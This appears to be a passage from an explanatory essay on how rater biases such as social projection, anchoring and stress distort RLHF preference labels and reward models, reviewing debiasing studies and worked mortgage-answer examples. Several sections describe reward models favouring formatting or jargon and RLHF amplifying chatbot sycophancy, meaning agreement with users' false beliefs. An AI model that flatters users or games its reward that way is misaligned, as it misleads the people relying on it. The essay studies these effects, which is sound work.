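reported gap = (1 − w) × users' gap + w × rater's gap

The weight w measures how much the rater projects. At w = 0 the rater reports what users want, and at w = 1 the rater reports only their own preference. Subtracting the users' gap from both sides gives the error:

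error = w × (rater's gap − users' gap)

Suppose the gap in value between the plain answer A and the page-long answer B is 1 for first-time buyers, who prefer A, and −2 for the banker, who prefers B. With β = 1, a banker who did not project would choose A about 73% of the time. With w = 0.25, the reported gap is 0.25 and the banker chooses A about 56% of the time. With w = 0.5, the reported gap is −0.5 and the banker chooses A about 38% of the time, so most of the banker's labels favour B, the answer buyers like less.

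If all raters in a pool project to the same degree, their average error is w times the difference between the pool's average gap and the users' gap. When the pool resembles the users, this difference is zero and the individual errors cancel out, however strongly each rater projects. The cancellation is exact for the average gap but only approximate for the share of raters who choose A, because the logistic function is curved. If the developer has hired only bankers, hiring more bankers does not reduce the average error.

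*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports two experiments that show both outcomes. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine decisions with small amounts of money at stake, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted what the AI model GPT-4o would choose if it made the same decisions for a human user, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. In September 2025, another 300 people made the same decisions and predicted the average choices of other participants.

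Everyone in each experiment predicted the same set of numbers, so the researchers could measure projection as the slope of people's predictions against their own choices. When people predicted other participants, the slope was between 0.22 and 0.59, depending on the decision. It was 0.55 in the 100-token decision, so someone who gave 10 tokens more than average tended to predict that others would give 5.5 tokens more. When people predicted the AI, the slopes were between 0.15 and 0.49, on average 0.87 times as large as those for predictions about people. People who had used AI more did not project noticeably less.

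Individuals projected to a broadly similar degree in both experiments, but the groups' average errors were very different. In the 100-token decision, participants in the September experiment predicted that other participants would give 23.9 tokens on average, about 4 more than the true figure of 20.1. Participants in the January experiment predicted that GPT-4o would give 31.7, about 17 fewer than the 48.9 it gave. The September participants were predicting a group just like themselves, so their projections largely cancelled out. The January participants gave only 27.3 tokens themselves, far fewer than GPT-4o.

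The mixing model correctly predicts the direction of the January error but underestimates its size. The slope in that decision was 0.35 and people's average choice differed from GPT-4o's by about 22 tokens, so the model predicts an error of about 7.5 tokens, less than half the actual error. He and colleagues tested a model in which people simply average their own choice with the AI's true choice, and rejected it for every decision. People also assumed that GPT-4o would choose like people in general, which added a shared error.

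The mixing model is weakest in assuming that raters know what users want and only let their own taste interfere. A pool of bankers may not know what first-time buyers find useful. In that case, differences between individual bankers' labels would show only part of the pool's error, and a treatment that reduced w to zero would not remove the rest.

Each slope may reflect some reasonable inference as well as bias, although He and colleagues describe projection onto AI as a misperception. Dawes argued that people with little other evidence should let their own choices influence their predictions to some degree.

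The researchers also tested whether people had simply remembered their earlier choices and used them as anchors. They asked people to predict how much of 200 tokens GPT-4o would give away, a decision nobody had made in the first part of the experiment. People who had been more generous in the other giving decisions predicted that GPT-4o would give more. Their willingness to gamble was a much weaker predictor of their answers. People therefore seem to have projected their own level of generosity onto the AI, rather than just repeating a number they remembered.

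### Raters' opinions in labelling tasks

Studies of labelling have looked at how raters' own opinions relate to their labels, though not yet with preferences between AI outputs. *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, 2018) proposes a way to measure this relationship. Crowdworkers first receive guidelines and examples that explain when a statement's wording is biased. They then label statements about ten controversial topics, such as abortion and capital punishment, as "biased" or "neutral", with two statements on either side of the argument for each topic. Afterwards, they say how strongly they agree with a central claim about each topic, such as "Abortion should be legal".

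Hube and colleagues expected workers to label a statement as neutral more often if they agreed with it. Their paper describes the method and hypothesis but reports no results. Workers with opposite opinions label the same statements, so differences between the two groups' labels cannot come from the statements themselves. The design would not measure social projection in the strict sense, because workers apply a guideline rather than predict what other people think. But it would suit preference labels if researchers asked raters both what they prefer and what they predict users prefer.

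In *Whose Preferences*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed each of 1,000 crowdworkers 20 pairs of online comments, many of them offensive. The comments in a pair had similar meanings but mentioned different groups of people, such as two religions. The rater said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other, then predicted how the average American would answer.

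Raters usually gave the same answer to both questions, with the overlap ranging from 73% among LGBTQ+ raters to 90% among raters over 67. Much of this overlap would have occurred even without projection, because answers to both questions leaned towards treating the two comments alike. Lerner and colleagues also had no measure of what the average American thinks, so we can't tell which of the matching predictions were wrong. Raters over 67, for example, might have matched the average American better than LGBTQ+ raters did.

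Some differences between groups fit projection. Raters whose education ended with high school had lower odds than raters with a bachelor's degree of accepting different treatment for the two comments (odds ratio 0.79), and lower odds of predicting that the average American would accept it (0.72). The age differences do not fit, because raters aged 38 or over had lower odds than younger raters of accepting different treatment themselves (0.85) but higher odds of predicting that the average American would (1.27). If raters had only projected, their predictions would have differed in the same direction as their opinions, so the two age groups must also have held different beliefs about how the average American's view compared with their own.

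Predictions of this kind already serve as training data. Lerner and colleagues took their comment pairs from an older dataset of 6,902 pairs. Every pair had raters' predictions of the average American's view, but only 720 also had nine raters' own opinions. Lerner and colleagues had to use the predictions when they combined the two datasets to train classifiers that judge fairness, so the classifiers learned from what raters believed other people thought.

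## What a biased label does to the reward model

The standard choice model has no term for bias, so training can fit biased choices only by changing the answers' scores. The harm depends on whether the biases cancel out over many labels.

### One pair of answers under different biases

Suppose that first-time buyers prefer the plain mortgage answer A to the page-long answer B by a reward gap of Δ = 0.5. Let b stand for any bias in the rater's judgement, whether it comes from an anchor or from projection. With β = 1, the choice model becomes:

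P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ + b)

Without bias, 62% of labels favour A. The reward gap that best fits this share is the logarithm of the odds, so training recovers the true gap of 0.5.

Now suppose b is −0.8 for every rater. A pool of bankers could produce this bias by projecting. If their own gap is −1.1 and they give it half the weight (w = 0.5), their error is 0.5 × (−1.1 − 0.5) = −0.8. Only 43% of labels then favour A, and the fitted gap is −0.3. The reward model ranks B above A, and more labels make this mistake more likely. The chance that most labels favour A is about 5% with 100 labels and about one in a million with 1,000.

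An anchor of the same strength does much less damage if its direction is random. Suppose the labelling software displays a high score beside one answer and picks that answer at random for each rater, so that b is +0.8 for half the labels and −0.8 for the other half. A wins 79% of the time in one half and 43% in the other, which averages to 61%. The fitted gap shrinks to about 0.43, but A would stay ahead however strong the anchor was, because the two halves always average to more than 50% when A is the better answer. The developer needs about a third more labels than without the anchor to be equally sure that A is better.

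Finally, suppose that training the bankers halves their projection, from w = 0.5 to w = 0.25. The steady bias shrinks to −0.4, 52.5% of labels favour A, and the fitted gap is 0.1. The order is right again, but only narrowly, so the developer would need about 25 times as many labels as without bias to be equally sure of it.

### Which biases survive

A bias does lasting harm when it correlates with something in the text of the answers, or when all the raters share it.

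When answers are displayed in random order, any bias the order causes is unrelated to their text, so the reward model can't learn it from a feature of the text. But if raters follow suggestions from an AI judge that favours long answers, training can reproduce their choices by scoring longer answers higher. The reward model then also scores longer answers higher when no rater has read them.

The make-up of the pool of labelers matters because opposite biases can cancel out, even when they concern something in the text. This cannot happen if every labeler is a banker.

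Randomly choosing which answer gets the high score helps less if every rater sees the same screen, just as averaging helped little when all the workers scored translations in the same order. The error can cancel only across other pairs with similar answers where the high score was placed on the other side. A developer who collects many labels on a few pairs is therefore more exposed to this error than one who collects a few labels on many pairs.

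### When partial debiasing is enough

Reducing a bias may have a large effect or almost none, depending on whether it changes which answer ranks higher. If A is truly better than B by 0.5, cutting the bias from −0.8 to −0.6 leaves B ahead, but cutting it to −0.4 puts A ahead. If A is truly better by 2, it ranks higher even with a bias of −0.8, so reducing the bias doesn't change the order.

Across a whole dataset, the share of labels a bias reverses also depends on how close the answers are in quality. Suppose the bias works against the better answer in every pair, and the true gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 2. A bias of −0.8 reverses 40% of the pairs, and halving it brings this down to 20%. But if all the gaps are above 1, the original bias reverses no pairs, and if they are all below 0.3, even the halved bias reverses every pair. A developer therefore can't use the effect size from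 a debiasing experiment to predict how much a reward model would improve without also knowing how close the answers are.

The scores improve more gradually than the order. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate a model of human behaviour must be for the rewards inferred from it to be accurate. It covers demonstrations, where people perform a task themselves, not comparisons between answers. It proves that a tiny error in the model of the person can cause a very large error in the rewards, but the proof relies on an artificial person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset.

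Hong and colleagues also proved a more reassuring result under a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better never leads them to switch to vanilla. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the average KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the person's actual behaviour and the assumed behaviour. They also ran a test with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to crash because they misjudged gravity, and the inferred rewards became more accurate as the researchers modelled the players more realistically.

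The mortgage example behaves similarly. Halving the bias from −0.8 to −0.4 reduces the KL divergence between biased and unbiased choices from 0.079 to 0.020 and the squared error in the gap from 0.64 to 0.16, both about a quarter of their original values. But the order of the two answers changes abruptly when the bias passes −0.5.

A bias does less damage if the developer knows about it. Someone who knew that b was −0.8 could add 0.8 to the fitted gap of −0.3 and recover the true gap. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming people choose rationally, apart from random error, harmed the inferred rewards far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead, so they took a nearby reward and missed a better one further away. An algorithm that assumed rational choice inferred that the nearby reward was almost as good. Developers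 rarely know the size of b for real raters, although some methods vary β to discount labels suspected of bias.

### How little biased data it takes

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how few biased labels it takes to change a reward model. They removed the samples that contained bold text or lists from a dataset of 71,600 preference pairs. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers were the same except that one used bold text or a list, and always labelled the formatted answer as preferred. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 new pairs that also differed only in format. A reward model with no preference for the format should pick the formatted answer about half the time.

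| Biased pairs added | Picks the answer with bold text | Picks the answer with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

Adding 0.70% means adding at most about 500 pairs. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so most of these increases are much too large to be due to chance.

These biases were unusually easy to learn, however, because the formatted answer always won, the two answers differed in no other way, and the researchers had removed the examples that might have pointed the other way. An anchor that changes a few close decisions would leave a weaker pattern, and it would probably take more labels to have the same effect.

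*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined biases in a public preference dataset. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, the labels favoured an answer formatted as a list over one that wasn't 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time.

The researchers then tested four reward models trained on this dataset. They used an AI model to rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. The conflict rate was highest for vagueness and jargon, at over 50%, even though the training labels had leaned only slightly towards jargon.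 The rate was lowest for lists, because people liked those too.

The correlation of −0.12 comes from people judging the rewritten test pairs, whereas the labels used in training already leaned towards lists and jargon, so the two correlations don't show that training turned a mild dislike into a strong preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed the features more in the rewritten pairs because little else differed. The comparison does show that the reward model relied on these features in a way that people judging the same answers did not. It can't establish that the imbalance in the training labels caused this, but Zhang and colleagues' experiment makes that explanation more plausible because they added the biased labels themselves.

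Neither study traced anchoring or social projection from raters into a reward model. The results apply to those biases only where they lead raters to favour something in the text, as when bankers favour formulas.

### How optimisation amplifies a bias

A small error in a reward model can become a large one in the finished chatbot. Developers usually train the chatbot to earn high rewards while penalising it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Let λ be the strength of this penalty. If training worked perfectly, the chatbot's odds of giving A instead of B would change as follows:

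new odds = old odds × exp(learned gap / λ)

Suppose the chatbot gives only these two answers and starts out giving them equally often. With λ = 1, it would end up giving A exactly as often as the labels favoured it. With λ = 0.1, the value that Zhang and colleagues used for direct preference optimisation, a small difference in how often the labels favoured each answer would become a much larger difference in how often the chatbot gives it. Some developers instead use best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot writes N answers and the user receives the one with the highest reward.

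| Bias | Labels favouring A | Learned gap | Chatbot gives A (λ = 0.1) | Best of 10 gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0.50 | 99% | 99.9% |
| Always −0.8 | 43% | −0.30 | 5% | 0.1% |
| +0.8 or −0.8 at random | 61% | 0.43 | 99% | 99.9% |
| Always −0.4 | 52.5% | 0.10 | 73% | 99.9% |

Best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking of the answers, so halving the bias works as well as removing it in this example. Training with a penalty also depends on the size of the gap between the answers' scores, so the remaining bias still makes the chatbot miss many good answers.

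*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves general versions of these results, defining sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief. Optimisation makes a chatbot more sycophantic if agreeing answers are overrepresented among the answers with high rewards. When optimisation is weak, this depends on whether agreeing answers get higher rewards on average than answers that correct the user. When it is strong, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers get lower rewards on average. The change also depends on how varied the chatbot's answers were before optimisation, since there is little sycophancy to amplify if it almost never agreed with false beliefs.

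Shapira and colleagues then traced the difference in reward to the labels on comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, the only comparisons that can create it. With unlimited data and raters who fit the choice model, agreeing answers get a higher reward on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing them in these comparisons is positive.

Raters can choose agreement more often even when its average reward is lower. Suppose a developer compares each of ten agreeing answers with the same correction. Nine of them win 60% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet the average reward for the agreeing answers is about 0.1 lower than the correction's, because the absurd answer's very low reward outweighs the small advantages of the other nine. A developer who measures bias only by counting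 choices could therefore get its direction wrong.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, which the theory predicts. These experiments support the account of amplification, but they don't show that raters caused the higher scores. A reward model may also favour a wrong answer because it fails to recognise the right one.

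Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because an agreeing answer may seem more supportive, or because the rater may share the user's false belief. If shared beliefs matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. The researchers have not tested this conjecture.

### Conditions that affect many raters at once

A pool of raters can also share a bias because of how they work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that prolonged stress, for instance from reading about abuse or self-harm, could lead raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing such an answer by δ, then:

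average preference = p₀ + fδ

Here p₀ is the probability without stress. If stress affects 20% of labels and raises the probability by 15 percentage points, the average rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. That adds 0.12 to the learned gap. With λ = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of a comforting answer by about 3.3, so a chatbot that gave that answer half the time would now give it 77% of the time.

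This shift remains even if each rater's stress is independent of the others', because it always pushes in the same direction. When raters work under the same conditions, their errors may also be correlated, which makes their labels less informative than those of the same number of independent raters. Survey statisticians estimate this loss with the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of raters in a group and ρ is the correlation within it. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average shift of 3 points harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

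All these values are illustrative. The paper has no data from raters, and most of the evidence it cites on stress comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material. Public preference datasets rarely include workload, breaks or what a rater had been reading, so outside researchers cannot easily check the idea. A company could search its own records for labels that drift during a shift or after a run of distressing prompts. It would have to account for changes in the prompts and instructions, which could cause similar drift.

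The usual test of a reward model, which checks whether it predicts labels held back from training, would miss a bias of this kind. If the same pool of raters produced those labels under the same conditions, the labels contain the same bias, and a reward model that has learned it will score better. This applies whether the raters all saw the same anchor or are all bankers who project their liking for formulas. To detect the bias, the developer needs labels from people who did not see the anchor or, in the bankers' case, from the first-time buyers themselves.

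## Watching others decide: the observational learning experiments

Developers need extra labels from other people to detect a bias that all their raters share, so training the raters to avoid the bias may be cheaper. Most debiasing training explains a bias to people, or tests them and shows them how biased their answers were. *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning* (Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2021) tested whether people can also learn by watching somebody else make the same kinds of judgement. Experiment 1 measured anchoring and social projection before and after training, and Experiments 2A and 2B taught people a rule for using advice. None of these experiments involved AI outputs or preference labels.

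### The video, the game and the observers

In Experiment 1, 277 people, with an average age of about 26, came to a university laboratory in Boston for about three hours and received $30 each. They sat in private cubicles and took about 45 minutes of tests. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of four activities:

- 74 people took a five-minute break. They were the control group.
- 73 people watched *Unbiasing Your Biases II*, a 30-minute training video from a research agency of the US intelligence services. A narrator defines each bias, actors commit it, and the narrator suggests remedies, such as considering a different starting number or another person's perspective.
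- 66 people played *Missing: The Final Secret*, a video game in which the player tries to clear their employer of a crime. Along the way, players make judgements that tend to bring out the biases, such as estimating how long the average American spends on social media. After each of the three levels, experts explain the biases, and players see how biased their own answers were and try practice questions. Players who keep giving biased answers get more practice, up to 16 questions. The game took 58 minutes on average.
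- 64 people watched someone else play the game. Their monitors showed the player's screen live, with sound, from beginning to end. They could not see or talk to the player, who did not know that anyone was watching.

Everyone then took another 45 minutes of tests, with new questions of the same kinds. Earlier trials had found that both the video and the game reduce these biases, so Yoon and colleagues could compare watching others decide with two methods known to work.

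The scores below run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means less bias.

| Group | Anchoring score, before and after | dz | Projection score, before and after | dz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 36.5, 37.8 | No significant change | 47.4, 48.5 | No significant change |
| Video | 36.3, 44.8 | 0.81 | 48.4, 52.4 | 0.45 |
| Playing | 37.1, 50.3 | 1.06 | 49.6, 66.7 | 1.21 |
| Watching | 35.9, 45.9 | 0.82 | 48.9, 61.0 | 0.99 |

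Watching reduced anchoring about as much as the video did. It reduced social projection much more than the video did (d = 0.83), but less than playing did (d = 0.54). These comparisons adjust for people's scores before training.

The video reduced projection less than one would expect from its dz of 0.45. People who watched it did not have significantly better final scores than people who had only taken a break.

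Watching did not remove most of the anchoring, even with a dz of 0.82. Observers gained 10 points on the anchoring scale but were still less than halfway to a perfect score. They took the final tests in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

### How the scales count bias

Whether the improvement would help a rater depends on what earns a high score. In most of the anchoring questions, people see or think of an anchor and then estimate a number that has a right answer. For example, they say whether *The Godfather* first appeared in cinemas before or after 1991, and then estimate the year, which was 1972. Other anchors are unrelated to the question, such as the last four digits of the participant's social security number. In some questions people supply the anchor themselves. When they estimate how long a puma is pregnant, they are expected to start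 from the nine months of a human pregnancy.

The score for each of these questions is:

score = 1 − |right answer − estimate| / |right answer − anchor|

Someone who repeats the anchor, 1991, scores 0. Someone who says 1980 is 8 years from the right answer, 1972, and the anchor is 19 years from it, so they score 1 − 8/19, or about 0.58. The researchers also gave a 0 to any estimate on the far side of the anchor and a 1 to any estimate on the far side of the right answer. An estimate of 1975, which is three years late, scores 0.84, but an estimate of 1950, which is 22 years early, scores 1.

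Four of the 18 anchoring questions on each test are about happiness. People predict how happy they would be after an event such as losing their job, think about what they would be doing each day, and predict again. The idea is that people focus too much on the event at first, so a large revision is a sign of bias. People who give the same number twice get a perfect score. But someone might also repeat the number because they are anchored on their first prediction, the error the rest of the scale is meant to catch.

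The projection scale combines two kinds of question. In 13 of the 23 questions on each test, people give their opinion or describe a habit, then estimate how common it is. One question asks whether it is good that US Supreme Court justices serve for life. In a poll, 60% of Americans said no. A participant who also says no and thinks that 92% of Americans agree has overestimated agreement by 32 points out of a possible 40, and scores 1 − 32/40, or 0.2. Any estimate at or below the poll figure scores 1, so a participant who says that 10% agree gets a perfect score despite being wrong by 50 points, while one who says 66% is wrong by only 6 points and scores 0.85.

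Some projection that Dawes would call reasonable also lowers people's scores. A person who likes lifetime appointments and knows nothing else about public opinion should guess that two thirds of people agree, according to the formula from the urn of chips. Only 33% agreed, so this guess would score about 0.49.

The other ten questions ask people to rate themselves and then another participant. For example, they rate how adventurous they are on a scale from 1 to 7, then how adventurous the other participant is likely to be. The score is the difference between the two ratings, divided by the largest difference possible given the self-rating. Someone who gives themselves a 6 and the other person a 4 scores 2/5, or 0.4. Rating the other person 1 would score 1, and rating them 6 would score 0.

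These questions have no right answer to compare with. Suppose the average participant rates their own adventurousness as 5. Someone who also rates themselves 5, and predicts a 5 for a stranger, has made the best possible guess but gets the lowest possible score. They could get a perfect score by predicting a 1.

### When over-correction looks like debiasing

A participant could therefore get a perfect projection score by assuming that almost nobody agrees with them and that everybody else is their opposite. Smaller overcorrections would also make the scoring exaggerate the benefit of training. The video and the game both warn people against assuming that others are like them, and some people may have started to assume that others are different. Yoon and colleagues argue that training improved accuracy, on the grounds that many of their questions had objectively correct answers. That holds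 for estimates that moved towards the correct answer, but the scores don't show how many went past it.

The rise in the projection scale's reliability hints that some people may have done this. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, is higher when people who score well on some questions also tend to score well on the others. For projection, it averaged 0.63 before training and 0.86 afterwards. This could happen if some people learned a blanket rule, such as "other people are not like me", and applied it to every question. It could also happen if the training helped some people more than others, and some rise was likely anyway because the four groups now had different scores. Comparing people's estimates directly with the poll figures would be a better test, because it would show whether trained people had become more accurate or had just lowered their estimates.

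The anchoring results leave less room for over-correction, because an average score of 46 means that observers reached or passed the right answer on fewer than half the questions. However, the anchoring scale's reliability averaged only 0.54 before training and 0.57 afterwards, below the 0.7 researchers usually hope for, although Yoon and colleagues note that other scales of decision-making are often no better. Low reliability doesn't explain why the trained groups improved and the control group didn't, because random error affects every group. It does make real differences between groups harder to detect, so watching and the video may have had different effects on anchoring that this test didn't detect.

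Over-correction matters more for raters than for people answering trivia questions. Every anchor in Experiment 1 was wrong, so people who distrusted the anchors were usually right. But the scores that raters see are often correct or nearly correct. If a colleague correctly gives the mortgage answer with the repayment formula a 3, a trainee who has learned to move away from other people's numbers will score it less accurately than one who is anchored.

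Over-correction is also a problem with projection. In the model of the banker's labels, it means giving one's own taste a negative weight. Suppose one answer to the mortgage question gets the interest rate wrong, so first-time buyers prefer the correct answer by a reward gap of 1 and the banker prefers it by 2. With β = 1, a banker who did not project at all would choose the correct answer 73% of the time. With a weight of −0.5, the reported gap is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and the banker would choose the correct answer only 62% of the time. The banker makes more mistakes because they assume that buyers can't want what bankers want. Krueger and Clement's students also got most of their limited accuracy from projecting, so training that stops people from projecting needs to give them a better basis for their judgments.

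### What the observers learned from

People in the watching group saw the experts' explanations, the suggested remedies, the practice questions and the feedback on the player's answers, as well as the player's decisions. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the way the game presents this information could explain why watching it worked better than the video. Watching the game also took about twice as long as watching the video. A group that saw the expert reviews without any player would have helped separate these possibilities.

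Whom the observers watched made no detectable difference. How well observers did was almost unrelated to the bias their players showed during the game (r = 0.04) or to the players' own improvement (r = 0.09). Carey Morewedge says in an interview with Boston University's business school (Insights@Questrom, *New Research Shows People Can Substantially Improve Their Decision-Making by Observing Others*) that observers learned equally well from successes and failures, but this claim is stronger than the data support. With at most 64 observers, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.3.

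If the player's skill really doesn't matter, a developer could show raters a recording of almost anyone. But the result also fits a less interesting explanation, in which observers learned from the expert reviews, which were part of the game whoever was playing. In that case the player may have contributed little beyond keeping the observers' attention. (Observers rated the experience as only about as engaging as the video.)

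The researchers suggest that training works partly by teaching people to recognise when a bias might affect them. They tested recognition by describing people who showed one of the biases and asking which bias it was. In all three trained groups, those who improved more on this test also tended to reduce their own bias more, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.42. But the video group improved most on recognition and least on projection. Its average recognition score rose from 31 to 72, compared with a rise from 32 to 58 for the group that watched others decide. A developer who chooses training by quizzing raters on the names of biases could easily pick the wrong one.

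Morewedge describes the study as an "existence proof" and says that the team's video games cost $7 million to produce and test. Observational training would be cheap for a developer who already had such a game, because one recording could serve any number of raters. For a developer who had to make something new, the cost would depend heavily on whether the observers needed the expensive parts of the games.

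### Teaching people to average

Yoon and colleagues designed Experiments 2A and 2B to separate watching from being told. They used a much simpler lesson, which was to average your own estimate with someone else's.

Suppose a teapot weighs 3 pounds. You guess 2 and another person guesses 5, so your errors are 1 pound and 2 pounds. The average of the guesses is 3.5, which is closer than either guess because one was too low and the other too high. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll call this bracketing in their paper *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. If you had guessed 4 and the other person 6, the average would be 5. Its error of 2 pounds equals the average of your two errors, but is larger than your own error of 1 pound. Larrick and Soll found that many people wrongly believe averaging does no better than the average judge, even though it must do better whenever the guesses bracket the truth.

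Researchers measure how much people use advice with a formula called weight on advice, which Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, write as:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If you guess 2 pounds, hear someone else's guess of 4 and change yours to 2.5, your weight on advice is 0.5/2, or 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0, averaging the two guesses gives 0.5, and adopting the advice gives 1. Bailey and colleagues, who combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people, note that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, less than averaging would require. One explanation, given in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, is that people are anchored on their own first estimate. If so, the averaging rule counters one kind of anchoring, although neither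 experiment measured anchoring separately.

The participants, 896 in Experiment 2A and 494 in Experiment 2B, worked online. They estimated the weights of ten household objects from pictures and dimensions. For each object they gave a first estimate, saw an estimate that supposedly came from another participant, revised their own, and then learned the true weight. They did the same with ten more objects after one of four treatments:

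- no training, so that they only had the practice from the first ten objects;
- a paragraph explaining why averaging improves accuracy;
- a five-minute screen recording of someone using a calculator to average her own estimates with the advice;
- the paragraph followed by the recording.

The woman in the recording was a research assistant posing as a participant. Viewers had to work out for themselves what she was doing, so these experiments isolate observation much better than the game did.

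The two experiments used different advice. In Experiment 2A, it was the median estimate from the participants in Experiment 2B, which the researchers had run first. In Experiment 2B, an algorithm calculated each piece of advice from the person's own estimate:

advice = 2 × (true weight + small random error) − initial estimate

Averaging the initial estimate with the advice leaves only the true weight and the small error. Someone who guessed 2 pounds for a 5-pound stool would see advice of about 8 pounds, and averaging the two would bring them within 0.15 pounds of the truth. The recording in Experiment 2B, unlike the one in Experiment 2A, also showed the true weights, so viewers saw that averaging helped every time.

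The table gives the between-group effect, d, on the second set of objects.

| Measure | 2A: recording against no training | 2A: both against paragraph alone | 2B: recording against no training | 2B: both against paragraph alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the averaging rule | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Weight on advice | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Share of estimates that improved | 0.44 | Not significant | 0.55 | 0.31 |
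| Overall gain in accuracy | Not significant | Not significant | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The researchers measured use of the averaging rule by how close each revised estimate came to the exact average of the initial estimate and the advice. They could not rely on the average weight on advice alone, because it would also be 0.5 if half the group ignored the advice and half adopted it completely.

People learned the rule from the recording, and they were more likely to use it when they had both the recording and the paragraph than when they had only the paragraph. The researchers suggest that watching showed people how to apply the written rule or reminded them to use it. But the paragraph was at least as effective as the recording and took less time. In Experiment 2A, the paragraph explained about 25% of the variation in rule use that other factors left unexplained, compared with 7% for the recording.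 A developer with one simple rule to teach should probably start by writing it down.

With the ordinary advice of Experiment 2A, people who saw the recording improved more of their estimates, but neither the recording nor the paragraph significantly improved overall accuracy. The participant's estimate and the advice bracketed the true weight only 25% of the time, so on most objects both were wrong in the same direction. Even someone who averaged perfectly would have improved only 66% of their estimates.

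Yaniv et al. (2012) point out that averaging reduces random error but gets close to the truth only if any constant bias is small. Bankers who all overrate the repayment formula would therefore gain little from averaging their scores.

Experiment 2B shows that people can learn the rule and benefit from it when the advice is ideal. No real adviser knows the right answer and errs by the same amount as the person in the opposite direction, so the accuracy gains are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Yoon and colleagues say they report accuracy to satisfy readers' curiosity, not to make strong claims about it. They also point out that measuring only rule use, or only accuracy, might have led to a very different conclusion about the training.

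### Advice from an AI that is wrong

Experiment 1 rewarded people for moving away from an anchor number on the screen, while Experiments 2A and 2B taught people to move towards a number given as advice. These lessons are compatible because only the advice was informative. But a rater who sees a score beside an answer has to decide whether to move towards the score or away from it.

If two estimates have no constant bias and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination uses this weight:

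best weight on advice = own squared error / (own squared error + adviser's squared error)

The squared errors are averages over many judgements. If both people are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, and the averaging rule is exactly right. If the adviser's average squared error is four times as large as the other person's, the best weight is 0.2. *Context of advice* describes an experiment in which the advice came from a random number generator, so the best weight was zero.

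The errors may also be correlated. If they are equally large and their correlation is 0.9, averaging reduces the average squared error by only 5%. Yoon and colleagues warn that people may keep averaging in situations like this, where it no longer works. Viewers in Experiment 2A copied the averaging even though the recording never showed that it improved accuracy. Observers could presumably pick up a bad habit in the same way, and the researchers cite earlier work in which people became more biased by watching others.

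Under the averaging rule, training raters to give more weight to advice could reverse a preference label. Suppose a rater privately thinks that the plain mortgage answer A deserves a 4 out of 7 and the page-long answer B a 3. An AI judge that favours long answers suggests 4 for A and 6 for B. With a typical weight on advice of 0.3, the rater's final scores are 4 for A and 3.9 for B, so the label still favours A. If training raises the weight to 0.5, B's score rises to 4.5 and the label favours B. The rater has done what the training taught, but the developer has recorded the AI's preference for long answers as a human one.

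Raters would usually make fewer mistakes if they gave good advice more weight. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, people gave their own judgement too much weight with every type of adviser, even with feedback after each decision. On average, they missed 13% of the possible gain in accuracy.

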